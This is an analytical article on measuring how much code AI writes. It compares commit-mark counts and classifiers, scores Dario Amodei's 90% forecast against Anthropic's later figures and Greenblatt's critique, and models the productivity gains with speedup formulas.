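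The 4 percent is best read as a minimum for AI's involvement. AI use leaves no mark when a programmer commits the code under her own name, whether she used a completion tool, pasted in a chatbot's answer, or had an agent edit her files. Some agents don't mark the commits they make, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that OpenAI's agent, Codex, commits under the programmer's own login and that fewer than 2 percent of its commits carry any marker. *Agent or Human?* (2026) excludes Codex for this reason, and notes that the label "human" in its data doesn't establish that nobody used AI.

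*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) shows how much the count depends on the choice of mark. In data up to the autumn of 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining two kinds of search. Searching for Claude's own account alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. They also compared their results with a separate collection of pull requests and found that Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but left a trace in only 843 commits. One reason is that projects often squash a pull request, combining all its commits into one as they merge it, which can remove the signatures.

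Counting marked commits can also exaggerate AI's share of the code. As with pull requests, a whole commit counts even if AI wrote only one line of it, so "authored by Claude Code" overstates what the mark shows. Commits also vary in length. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by an agent called OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people in the same projects. If AI makes 5 percent of commits and its commits are on average twice as long as the others, it writes about 9.5 percent of the lines.

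### Newer counts

Several newer counts cover different collections of code. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives figures for all public commits. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, looked at marks in fifteen large projects, and *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) extended this to 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software most depends on. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) covers plugins for Claude Code, whose developers are among its most enthusiastic users. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* samples pull requests instead of commits.

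| Source | What it counts | Period | Share with an AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | All public GitHub commits | Week of 29 September 2025 | 0.7% (Claude Code only) |
| AI Focus | All public GitHub commits | Week of 16 March 2026 | 4.5% (Claude Code), about 5% (all tools) |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Non-bot commits in projects with at least one AI commit | March 2026 | 6.7% |
| RedMonk | Commits to fifteen large projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
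| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to 5,682 widely used repositories | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* | Commits to Claude Code plugins | Published August 2026 | 34.9% (Claude only) |
| Amplifying | 600 recent public pull requests | August 2026 | 21% |

Marked AI use grew fast. In the widely used packages, the share was 0.48 percent in August 2025, so it rose elevenfold in eleven months. RedMonk pointed out that some of this growth may be new labelling rather than new use, because tools people already had began marking their output.

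In the AI Focus figures, Claude Code's weekly commits rose by 2.4 million between September and March, while weekly commits without its mark doubled from about 27.5 million to 55.2 million. AI tools probably drove part of that growth, and if so, a good deal of their work is not marked as AI-written.

It is hard to tell whether O'Laughlin and his co-authors' forecast of 20 percent is on track. Amplifying's 21 percent doesn't show whether it is, because that figure is a share of pull requests from a small sample and includes every agent. *The AI coding tool index* uses GitHub's search, which only approximates large totals. The same query for July 2026 returned about 9.5 million commits and, seconds later, about 11 million. The March rate of 2.6 million a week comes to about 11.5 million a month, so marked commits may have stopped growing by the summer. But the two sites may count differently,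 and a search error this large could hide a fair amount of growth.

### What public code can reveal about a company

Most of the code that the executives' percentages describe is private, so neither method can measure it. Daniotti's team argued that their results may apply more widely, because commercial software relies heavily on open-source code and because their 29 percent was close to the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon. The second argument is weak because Nadella's figure for Microsoft was a rough 20 to 30 percent of an unspecified body of code, which could match a share of public Python functions by coincidence.

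A company's share could easily be higher than the public one, because it can pay for the best tools and tell its engineers to use them. It could also be lower if the company restricts outside tools or mostly maintains old code. Even within public code, the marked share ranges from under 1 percent in some large projects to 35 percent in Claude Code plugins. The 4 percent that O'Laughlin and colleagues gave for public commits is compatible with a statement they quoted in the same article from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that the tool wrote "pretty much 100%" of "our code".

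Figures from public code are more useful for checking claims about programmers in general, including the industry-wide reading of Amodei's 90 percent forecast. Counting code marked as AI-written can refute only a claim that AI writes very little, because the count is a minimum and any amount of AI code could be unmarked. A classifier can also refute a claim that is too high. If the classifier estimate of 29 percent is even roughly right, AI was writing far less than 90 percent of Americans' public Python functions at the end of 2024.

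A company could let an outside researcher check a figure such as Google's internal count by running a classifier on its private repository. The researcher could test the classifier on the company's code from before 2020 to measure how often it wrongly flags engineers' work, and on code logged in recent agent sessions to measure how much AI code it misses. The researcher could then correct for both errors using rates from the company's own code instead of rates from GitHub.

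## How to judge the forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast is the best known of the executives' predictions and the easiest to score, because he gave a number and a date. Amodei has said more than once that it came true, but Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research analysis of the claim, concluded in October 2025 that it had not. They disagreed partly because they were counting different code.

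### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the forecast while answering a question about jobs. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, the Council's president, Michael Froman, asked whether AI would let people do more than before or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei turned to programming because AI was making some of its fastest progress there. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code "in three to six months", which means between 10 June and 10 September 2025. He was more cautious about the twelve-month forecast, saying that by 10 March 2026 "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it.

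Greenblatt complained that people often drop the "may" from the twelve-month statement and report it as something Amodei expected. Someone who put the chance at 30 percent, and so expected it not to happen, could honestly have used the same words. The twelve-month statement is therefore nearly impossible to score, and only the six-month one is a real test.

Amodei then said programmers would still have to decide what app to make, settle its overall design, make the new code work with code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. While such tasks remained, he thought AI would make programmers more productive. He thought AI systems would eventually take over those tasks too, in programming and every other industry, but he gave no date. He therefore didn't predict that 90 percent of programmers would be redundant by September. Some listeners understandably thought he had,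 because the question was about unemployment.

### Settling the terms

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was discussing the whole labour market, so "the code" most naturally means code written by programmers everywhere. But he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to experience inside Anthropic. Greenblatt scored it as a forecast about Anthropic and called this the charitable choice.

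Whether the forecast came true also depends on which code counts. A company like Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of exercises, many of them in programming, and training strengthens whatever worked. In these exercises the model writes a great deal of code that nobody will ever use. If that code counted, AI could have passed 90 percent at Anthropic long before Amodei made his forecast.

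Redwood Research decided which code to count with a rule about the kind of work. Code counts if employees sometimes write that kind of code or might otherwise have written it, and if it ends up in the company's repositories. Under this rule, a web page for viewing the results of an experiment counts even if nobody would have bothered to build it by hand. Exercises that an AI system generates automatically as training material don't count, but an exercise that an employee might plausibly have built does. Greenblatt wanted to include some useful code that people never merge, but he didn't see how to measure it.

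Unless a speaker says otherwise, a percentage of "the code" is an average over all of it, so one team reaching 90 percent doesn't show that the whole company has. Greenblatt took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean a 50 percent chance by about four and a half months and roughly a 65 percent chance by six. It seems fairest to judge the forecast at six months, on 10 September 2025.

### All software

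The forecast was wrong by a wide margin if it meant programmers in general. Alphabet's finance chief put the share of Google's code written by AI at nearly half in October 2025, a month after the deadline. An average of 90 percent across all software would have required ordinary banks, hospitals and government offices to be far ahead of Google, which builds its own AI models and pushes its engineers to use them. Google's figure was still only 75 percent in April 2026. The outside counts of public code were also far below 90 percent, though they can't establish the share in private code.

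People at Anthropic didn't claim that the whole industry had reached 90 percent, either. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as expecting most of the industry to see numbers like his own "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. IBM's Arvind Krishna had suggested 20 to 30 percent, which was probably much closer to the actual share.

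### Anthropic as a whole

In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", according to Redwood Research. He added that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Only the top of his range meets the forecast. At 70 percent, people and other programs are writing 30 lines in every hundred, three times as many as at 90 percent.

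Amodei was firmer the next month, when he told Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff followed up, Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". This was a substantial retreat, but he made it in passing and it wasn't widely reported. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025), for example, gave the figure as a share of the code used within the company. Greenblatt thought journalists had behaved reasonably, because Amodei had made the strong statement first and never clearly withdrew it.

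Greenblatt estimated that Claude wrote about 50 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged. He thought the share would be closer to 90 percent than 50 if it included any code that was useful at all, even scripts used only once. But he didn't think most people would take Amodei to mean that.

His 50 percent figure is an informed outsider's estimate, and nobody else could check it when he made it. His evidence consisted of Amodei's public remarks, private discussions with Anthropic employees, and a claim by an Anthropic employee at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code. He had come to think that claim was plainly false. He didn't say how many employees he had spoken to or whether any of them had seen a measurement, and he published no data from Anthropic's repositories.

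Figures Anthropic has since published come close to the forecast 90 percent, but a straight-line estimate from them falls well short of it at the September 2025 deadline. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark put Claude's share of merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, and in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. If the share rose in a straight line from 3 percent to 80, it gained 77 points in 15 months, or about 5 points a month. It would then have been roughly 37 percent at the deadline and 44 percent in mid-October.

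Claude's share surely didn't grow at a steady rate. It could have risen quickly to 70 percent by September and then more slowly, in which case the bottom of Amodei's range would have been correct. But Favaro and Clark reported that the amount of code each engineer merged began to climb in 2025 and climbed more steeply in 2026, which suggests that Claude's contribution also grew fastest late in the period. The share is very unlikely to have been 90 percent in September 2025 by the same measure, because it would then have had to stay flat or fall over the following eight months, while the models got much better and engineers gave them longer tasks.

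The figures that Anthropic and its staff have given since the forecast cover several different things:

| Date | Months after the forecast | Claude's share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | 7 | 90% | Code on "many teams" | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70–90% | Code across the company | Spokesperson, quoted by Fortune |
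| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| By mid-2026 | About 15 | 90% or more | Code including scripts and experiments | Leadership's estimate, cited by Anthropic |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | Contributions to the code base | Share-sale filing |

The spokesperson gave the same range in January that Amodei had given in September. Claude's share seems unlikely to have hardly changed in four months, so at least one of them was probably speaking loosely or counting something else.

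### What Anthropic measured in May 2026

The May figure is the best one available because Favaro and Clark explained in a footnote what it covers. It is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. They also gave two reasons why the true share is probably higher. Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated and no person typed.

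These gaps could raise the share above 90 percent. If Claude wrote 80 of 100 merged lines and 12 of the other 20 were auto-generated, then people and Claude together wrote 88 lines, and Claude's share of those is 80 ÷ 88, or 91 percent. For the share to pass 90 percent, slightly more than half of the unattributed lines would have to be auto-generated. Favaro and Clark didn't say how many were.

We can also guess Claude's share from the volume of code. The typical Anthropic engineer reportedly merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of this, the other 20 percent would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have been typing more by hand than before they had agents, and one employee told colleagues that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. If engineers typed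 as much as in 2024 and Claude wrote all the rest, its share would be 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5 percent. If they typed half as much, it would be about 94 percent. The weak point in this calculation is auto-generated code, which may also have grown. Still, it suggests that by the spring of 2026 Claude was writing around 90 percent of the code written by either people or Claude.

Favaro and Clark distinguished this measure from the one behind their leaders' public statements, which included scripts and experimental code. That supports Greenblatt's suspicion that the broader count is higher. It may also explain Amodei's confidence in October, since a figure near 90 percent could have been correct even then if he had the broader count in mind. But he would have needed to say so, and when Benioff asked about "all code," he answered by talking about teams.

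### The figure for September 2026

Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported from the filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code base in September. This is the first company-wide figure above 90 percent that Anthropic has given for its code base in a particular month.

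Greenblatt had asked for a number in a more official document and an explanation of how Anthropic measured it. The filing provides only the number. A company can be liable for materially false statements when it registers shares for sale, so Anthropic's lawyers will have checked the sentence more carefully than anyone checks a remark on stage. But Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic didn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a single edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also didn't disclose how much of Claude's code went into the product without a person editing it, and it warned investors that it calculates several operating metrics from internal data that no third party has verified.

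So the filing's 90 percent and the earlier 80 percent may not use the same measure. The jump in code volume is one reason for doubt. According to the filing, engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Favaro and Clark's figure for the second quarter was 8 times. The rise could be real, since Anthropic also reported that its own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. It could also come from a change in what Anthropic counts or from a few large automated jobs, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without the definitions.

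The press again widened the claim. Basu wrote in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Claude had contributed 90 percent of the company's code base in September, which confuses the code added that month with all the code the company has. That mistake would be serious for Microsoft, because so much of its code is old, but it may matter less for Anthropic, where most of the code could be very new. One quarter at 45 times the 2024 pace produces as much code per engineer as eleven years at the old pace. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* correctly described the figure as a share of September's contributions, but left out the "more than".

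Readers may also come across a 90 percent figure that doesn't measure lines of code. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90 percent of their work and "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development.

### Single teams and single engineers

If the forecast meant only that some teams at Anthropic would reach 90 percent, it probably came true on time. Greenblatt accepted in October 2025 that such teams existed, and it is unlikely that all of them reached that level only in the five weeks after the deadline. He called them a minority and Amodei spoke of "many teams", but both descriptions can be right, as they would be if the teams numbered twenty out of sixty.

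Claude could write 90 percent of the code on some Anthropic teams and still write only about half of the company's merged code. If those teams produced a quarter of the merged code and Claude wrote 37 percent of the rest, its average share would be 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 37, or about 50 percent.

On this reading, the forecast is too easy to meet. A small team starting a new project with an agent can reach 90 percent in a week, whatever is happening in the rest of the company. Nothing Amodei said in March suggests that he meant only the most enthusiastic teams, and a forecast about those teams would have been of little use to an audience asking about jobs. His remark about the companies Anthropic works with has the same weakness. He didn't name them in October or give any figures, and firms that work closely with an AI laboratory are likely to be among the heaviest users of AI.

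This problem is worse for claims by individual engineers. Cherny said that AI wrote 100 percent of his code, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But he created the tool, knows better than almost anyone how to use it, and works on a product that suits it. When Fortune asked Anthropic about the company more broadly, a spokesperson said AI wrote about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Cherny's own product, and 70 to 90 percent across the company. We can learn from a claim like his that a skilled person can work this way on at least some projects, but not how many of his colleagues do.

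### Amodei's defence

Amodei gave his fullest defence of the forecast early in 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel pressed him on how much the share of lines written by AI matters. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, already write all of the final software in a sense, but nobody measures programmers' productivity that way.

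Amodei agreed. He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then listed harder ones in order. The next is AI writing 100 percent of the lines, which he considered a big step up in productivity. After that, AI does 90 percent of the whole job, including setting up the computers, testing features and writing memos, and then 100 percent of the job as it exists today. Even then, engineers could move on to managing the AI's work. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent only at the end of the series. He said people had repeatedly confused the beginning of this series with its end.

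Amodei is right that people confused his forecast with a prediction about engineering jobs, and the March transcript supports him. Anthropic's continued hiring of engineers doesn't make the forecast false, because he hadn't predicted that hiring would stop. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he also told Benioff that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers.

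But this doesn't answer Greenblatt, whose test was merged lines rather than layoffs. By that measure, Anthropic was at about half. Greenblatt also agreed that the criterion was weak, guessing that even a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Calling it weak doesn't help Amodei much, because if reaching 90 percent of the lines is the easiest step in the series, missing the date for it is a reason to expect the later steps to take longer than he thinks. And "at least at some places" is a much smaller claim than the "world" Amodei described in March.

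### Wrong, or right but late

For Anthropic as a whole, the forecast was eight months to a year too early. If the gaps in the May 2026 count left out enough of Claude's work, the share had reached 90 percent by month 14. If they didn't, the first evidence of 90 percent is from month 18, three times the outer limit Amodei gave. Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, which meant June 2026 at the latest. His estimate was either right or slightly too early, and much closer than Amodei's in both cases.

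There is a case for judging the forecast generously. In March 2025, Claude's share of code at Anthropic had just begun to rise from the low single digits. Amodei forecast an enormous change, and it happened. A manager at an AI company who had dismissed him would have been badly unprepared a year later. The share was rising by around 5 points a month during this period, so a forecast that was wrong about the timing by eight months would miss by 40 points on the target date, making the error look worse than it was.

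On the other hand, the date was most of what Amodei was telling people. Plenty of programmers in early 2025 would have agreed that AI would write most code at some point, and a forecast that counts as right whenever the event happens can hardly fail. Amodei's added claim that it was at most six months away was wrong.

Greenblatt's scoring suggests that this miss should lower anyone's opinion of Amodei's forecasts only modestly. If Amodei gave the event a 65 percent chance by September, he gave a 35 percent chance to what actually happened, and outcomes with a 35 percent chance are common. Greenblatt guessed that, had he published his own probabilities, he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, where one bit means having given twice the probability to the actual outcome. With just two possible outcomes, for example, someone who had put 75 percent on "not by September" would have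 won by log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35), or 1.1 bits. That is a clear but small win, and a single miss is also too little evidence for multiplying all of Amodei's dates by three.

Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei told audiences in September and October that the forecast had held up, when by the ordinary meaning of his words it hadn't. Anthropic was also predicting extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt worried that the company would be slow to admit it if that forecast failed too. Governments and the public have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its models can do, so a habit of claiming success too early would do more harm than one missed forecast.

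He encouraged executives to make more forecasts, about the next three to twelve months and in terms that an outsider could apply. He suggested forecasting which programming tasks AI will be able to do alone, or how much faster it will make a company's engineers. The original forecast would have caused little argument if Amodei had said there was a 65 percent chance that, by 10 September 2025, Claude would be writing at least 90 percent of the lines Anthropic merged each month, not counting auto-generated code.

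## How to turn a share of code into a gain in speed

In June 2025, Sundar Pichai said that about 30 percent of Google's code used AI-generated suggestions and that AI had raised the company's "engineering velocity" by 10 percent (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said the two metrics were different and called the second more important.

Google expresses engineering velocity as the engineering capacity that AI has added, in hours per week. If an engineer now does 44 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, her velocity is up 10 percent. Work that used to take her 40 hours now takes 36.4, or 9 percent less time. Pichai called the 10 percent a massive number for an organization with tens of thousands of engineers, and he had a point, since for 30,000 engineers it is like having 3,000 more.

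Pichai said that the added hours are tough to measure and that Google tries to be rigorous, but he didn't explain how it estimates them. A company can log how long a task took with AI, but it has to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI. It could run an experiment, look up similar tasks from earlier years, or ask the engineers. These methods can give very different answers.

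### The formula

Three numbers connect AI's share of the writing to a gain in speed:

- f is the share of working time that went on writing code before AI;
- s is the share of that writing time that AI takes over;
- r is the time the programmer still needs for the part AI took over (prompting, waiting and checking), as a fraction of the time it took before.

Call the original working time 1. Everything other than writing code still takes 1 − f. The writing that AI doesn't touch takes f(1 − s). The rest of the writing used to take fs and now takes fsr. These three add up to 1 − fs(1 − r), and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

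speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f s (1 − r))

With f = 0.3, a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code:

| AI takes over (s) | Time still needed (r) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.88 |

In the second row, AI takes over 10.8 of the 12 hours, and the programmer still spends about 3.2 hours on that part. She saves about 7.6 hours, so the week's work takes her 32.4 hours. Tripling s from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the gain from 7 percent to only 23 percent.

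The third row shows the largest possible gain, because even if AI did all the writing instantly and perfectly, she would still have 28 hours of other work. In the last row, she gets slower because prompting the AI and repairing its code takes 50 percent longer than writing the code herself. A programmer whose AI does 90 percent of the writing could be 23 percent faster or 12 percent slower, depending on r.

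This calculation is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a machine gains when one of its parts gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, applies it to a job in which generating the design takes 20 percent of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and no improvement to that step alone could raise the factor above 1.25. The paper adds that the equation is an argument against a faulty extrapolation, not against large gains from AI in general. AI can also speed up the other 80 percent, but faster generation isn't evidence that it has.

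### Why a share of characters can't stand in for s

In the formula, s is a share of time, but companies count characters, lines or changes, so an executive's percentage can't simply be used as s. Suppose a programmer used to spend ten hours writing 1,000 lines, of which 700 were routine and took three hours, and 300 were difficult and took seven. If AI now writes the routine lines, its share of the lines is 70 percent but s is only 0.3. With f and r both at 0.3, the speedup is 1.07, whereas using 0.7 for s would give 1.17.

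The share of code that AI writes can also understate the gain in speed. A programmer may spend a day finding a bug that takes one line to fix. An AI that finds the bug saves most of that day but adds almost nothing to the count of AI-written lines.

The value of r also depends on how people work. If a programmer waits ten minutes for an agent to finish, that time counts toward r unless she spends it on other work, such as reviewing a colleague's code. So even slow agents could lower r, as long as the programmer can switch between jobs without losing track of what she was doing.

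Checking is harder to avoid. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) cites research in which programmers spent more of a session verifying suggestions than on any other activity. r is therefore unlikely to be near zero wherever people still read what the AI writes.

### How much of the week goes on writing code

The calculated gain in speed depends on what the researchers counted as coding. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025, *Time Warp*) asked 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Coding took about 11 percent of the time, communication and meetings 12, debugging 9, designing new systems 6 and code review 5.

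These numbers are uncertain. Only 8 percent of the invited developers completed the survey, those who did were estimating from memory, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push that may have changed their usual week. The five largest activities add up to only 43 percent, so the figures are probably medians, and the average share of time spent coding could be somewhat higher. The formula needs the share from before AI, but some of the developers were already using AI tools, which could have lowered it.

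According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), surveys with detailed lists of activities find that developers spend about 11 to 16 percent of their week actively coding. The share rises above 60 percent if coding includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The review also cites a study that observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent about 58 percent of their time working out what existing code did.

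The choice makes a large difference. The table keeps r at 0.3:

| What counts as writing code | f | Speedup if s = 0.3 | Speedup if s = 0.9 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding alone (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Coding and debugging (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Coding, debugging, review and design (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.31 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
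| Coding in the broadest sense (*Knowledge Activation*) | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 2.50 |

The top two rows are the fairest for a claim about lines of code, because a line count measures only the writing. The value of 0.3 in the earlier examples is therefore generous. The bottom row suits an agent that also reads the existing code, runs the tests and debugs. But s must then be the share of all that work that AI does, and an AI that writes 90 percent of the lines may do far less than 90 percent of the debugging.

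Under the narrowest definition, where f is 0.11, Google's 10 percent would require AI to have saved more than four-fifths of all coding time, which is not believable for the tools of mid-2025. So either Google's engineers spend more of their week coding than Microsoft's, or AI was also helping them with other work, or the estimate is too high. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since programmers also ask AI to explain code and find errors. If f is 0.6, AI has to save only about 15 percent of the time that f covers, which is quite plausible.

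### What happens to the rest of the work

The formula assumes that the other work takes as long as before. Code review is the most obvious place where this could fail. The developers in the survey by Kumar and colleagues spent about 5 percent of a 40-hour week on it, or 2 hours. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2013 study that found developers spent 6.4 hours a week on it, or 16 percent.

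The programmer who saved 7.6 hours had a speedup of 1.23. If AI-written code takes her and her colleagues twice as long to review, she loses 2 of those hours at the lower figure, and her speedup falls to 1.16. At the higher figure, she loses 6.4 hours and her speedup falls to 1.03.

Review can strain a team even when each change takes no longer to review. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* describes a large company where output doubled under a productivity mandate and the load on reviewers doubled with it. The extra review was justified if the extra output was worth having, but the reviewers still had to find the time. Automated review overtook human review at that company, which could save a lot of time if the automated reviewers are good and lead to more repairs later if they aren't.

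Work can take longer to finish even when AI shortens the average task. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI does shorten the average task but makes very long ones more common, because some code looks fine at first and later needs extensive correction. For example, an engineer might handle tasks in the order they arrive, which is at random times but once every five hours on average. Without AI, each task takes four hours. With AI, nine out of ten take two hours and the tenth takes 16, so the average falls to 3.4. By the standard queueing formula, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion still rises from 12 hours to about 12.5, because other tasks wait behind the long ones.

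The speedup formula gives 4 ÷ 3.4, or 1.18, for this engineer. That is correct for her working time, but her customers now wait slightly longer. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives a simpler example of the same gap. If finished work was already waiting for review, producing it sooner doesn't bring the release forward.

### When AI adds code that nobody would have written

So far we have assumed that the amount of work stays the same. But people ask for more code when it becomes easier to produce, and some of the extra code isn't worth much. Suppose a team still writes 100 lines a week by hand, and AI adds 900 lines that are each worth 5 percent as much as a human-written line. AI now writes 90 percent of the code, but the team's output is worth only 100 + 900 × 0.05 = 145 human-written lines, or 1.45 times as much as before.

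More generally, if a is the AI-written share and v is the value of an AI line relative to a human one, then:

output compared with before = 1 + v × a ÷ (1 − a)

This assumes people still write as much code as before. If AI's lines replace theirs instead, output needn't change, and the gain is the time they save, which the first formula covers.

Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of their code. His reason, given in Redwood Research's analysis, was that AI lets them easily generate a lot of very low-value code. He thought the gain would be especially small if part of the 90 percent came from employees using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test the company's own product.

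A reader objected below the post that Greenblatt was counting merged code. The reader argued that the gain could be so small only if the quality of the code Anthropic merged had dropped sharply, and that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of their pull requests. The reader accepted that the gain would be below 10x but would have been surprised by anything under about 4x.

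If AI writes 90 percent of the code, output is 1 + 9v, where v is the value of the average AI line relative to a human line. A gain below 2 means the average AI line is worth less than a ninth of a human line, and a gain of 4 means it is worth a third. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader offered data on the value of an AI line.

Code review keeps out some bad code, and Greenblatt's argument is stronger for throwaway scripts than for merged lines. But reviewers mostly check whether code works and whether colleagues can maintain it. A dashboard that three people look at once a month can pass review, so the average line can become less valuable even if code quality holds up.

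*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives some evidence that this happens there. In an August 2025 survey, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included dashboards and other nice-to-have tools, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Some of that work could be very valuable, such as an experiment that saves a team from spending a month on the wrong approach. But people short of time usually skip the work they think matters least, so the survey supports Greenblatt's mechanism, though it doesn't show whether v is nearer a ninth or a third.

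### The companies' own figures for speed

Companies have published several direct claims about speed, and these avoid the conversion from a share altogether. Their evidence varies a great deal:

| Claim | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's engineering velocity, June 2025 | +10% | Company estimate, method not explained |
| A complex Google migration, April 2026 | 6 times faster | Executive's statement, no method given |
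| Two YouTube models, Nikolov and colleagues | 6.4 and 8 times faster | Approximate hours with and without AI |
| Small open-source models, Nikolov and colleagues | 1.7 times faster | Experts' estimates |
| Anthropic staff's productivity, August 2025 | +50% | Self-reported in a survey |
| Merged pull requests per Anthropic engineer per day | +67% | Counted, before and after Claude Code |

Semafor called claims about time, like the one Pichai made about the migration, "pretty impossible to fact-check". Pichai also described the migration as "particularly complex", which is a reason not to treat it as a typical job.

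*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, may help explain a number like that. It describes moving YouTube's AI models from TensorFlow, an older Google framework for building such models, to JAX, a newer one. One agent plans the migration, a second assigns the steps, and a third writes the code. Capacity, a trade publication, reported a similar division of labour in Pichai's example, but Google hasn't confirmed that the two are connected.

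The paper's headline range, 6.4 to 8 times faster, comes from only two models. An expert needed about 16 hours to migrate the first by hand and about 2 to review and fix the agents' version. For the second, the times were about 32 hours and about 5. These times give an r of 0.13 for the first and 0.16 for the second. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, or an r of 0.59, mainly because there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the result.

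Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use, so the hours exclude work on any subtle errors that appear later, and the agents covered only the coding part of the migration. The team may also have written the agents' instructions from the same two models used in the comparison, since both sets were YouTube models that people had already migrated by hand. On the other hand, the agents' version included extra work, because they wrote tests and the human experts hadn't.

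Even a sixfold gain on migrations does little for a company whose engineers spend most of their time on other work. If migrations take up 5 percent of their time, finishing them six times faster speeds up their work overall by a factor of about 1.04.

Anthropic's figures cover all of its engineers' work, which makes them more useful for judging a whole company. In the August 2025 survey, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20 percent. If those usage figures are shares of total working time, r was about 0.40 in the earlier year and 0.44 in the later one. By their own account, then, their productivity rose because they used Claude for more of their work, not because it saved them more time per task.

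There are good reasons to think the 50 percent gain is too high. Anthropic acknowledged that the answers weren't anonymous, that people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that memories of the previous year are unreliable. The gain also depends heavily on v, the value of the extra work. If 27 percent of the Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, the extra work is about 16 percent of all the work. Valuing it at nothing would cut the gain from 50 percent to about 26 percent, which is too low because the extra work had some value.

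The average also hides respondents who reported spending significantly more time on tasks with Claude's help, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. Others said they took longer because they were more thorough or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned.

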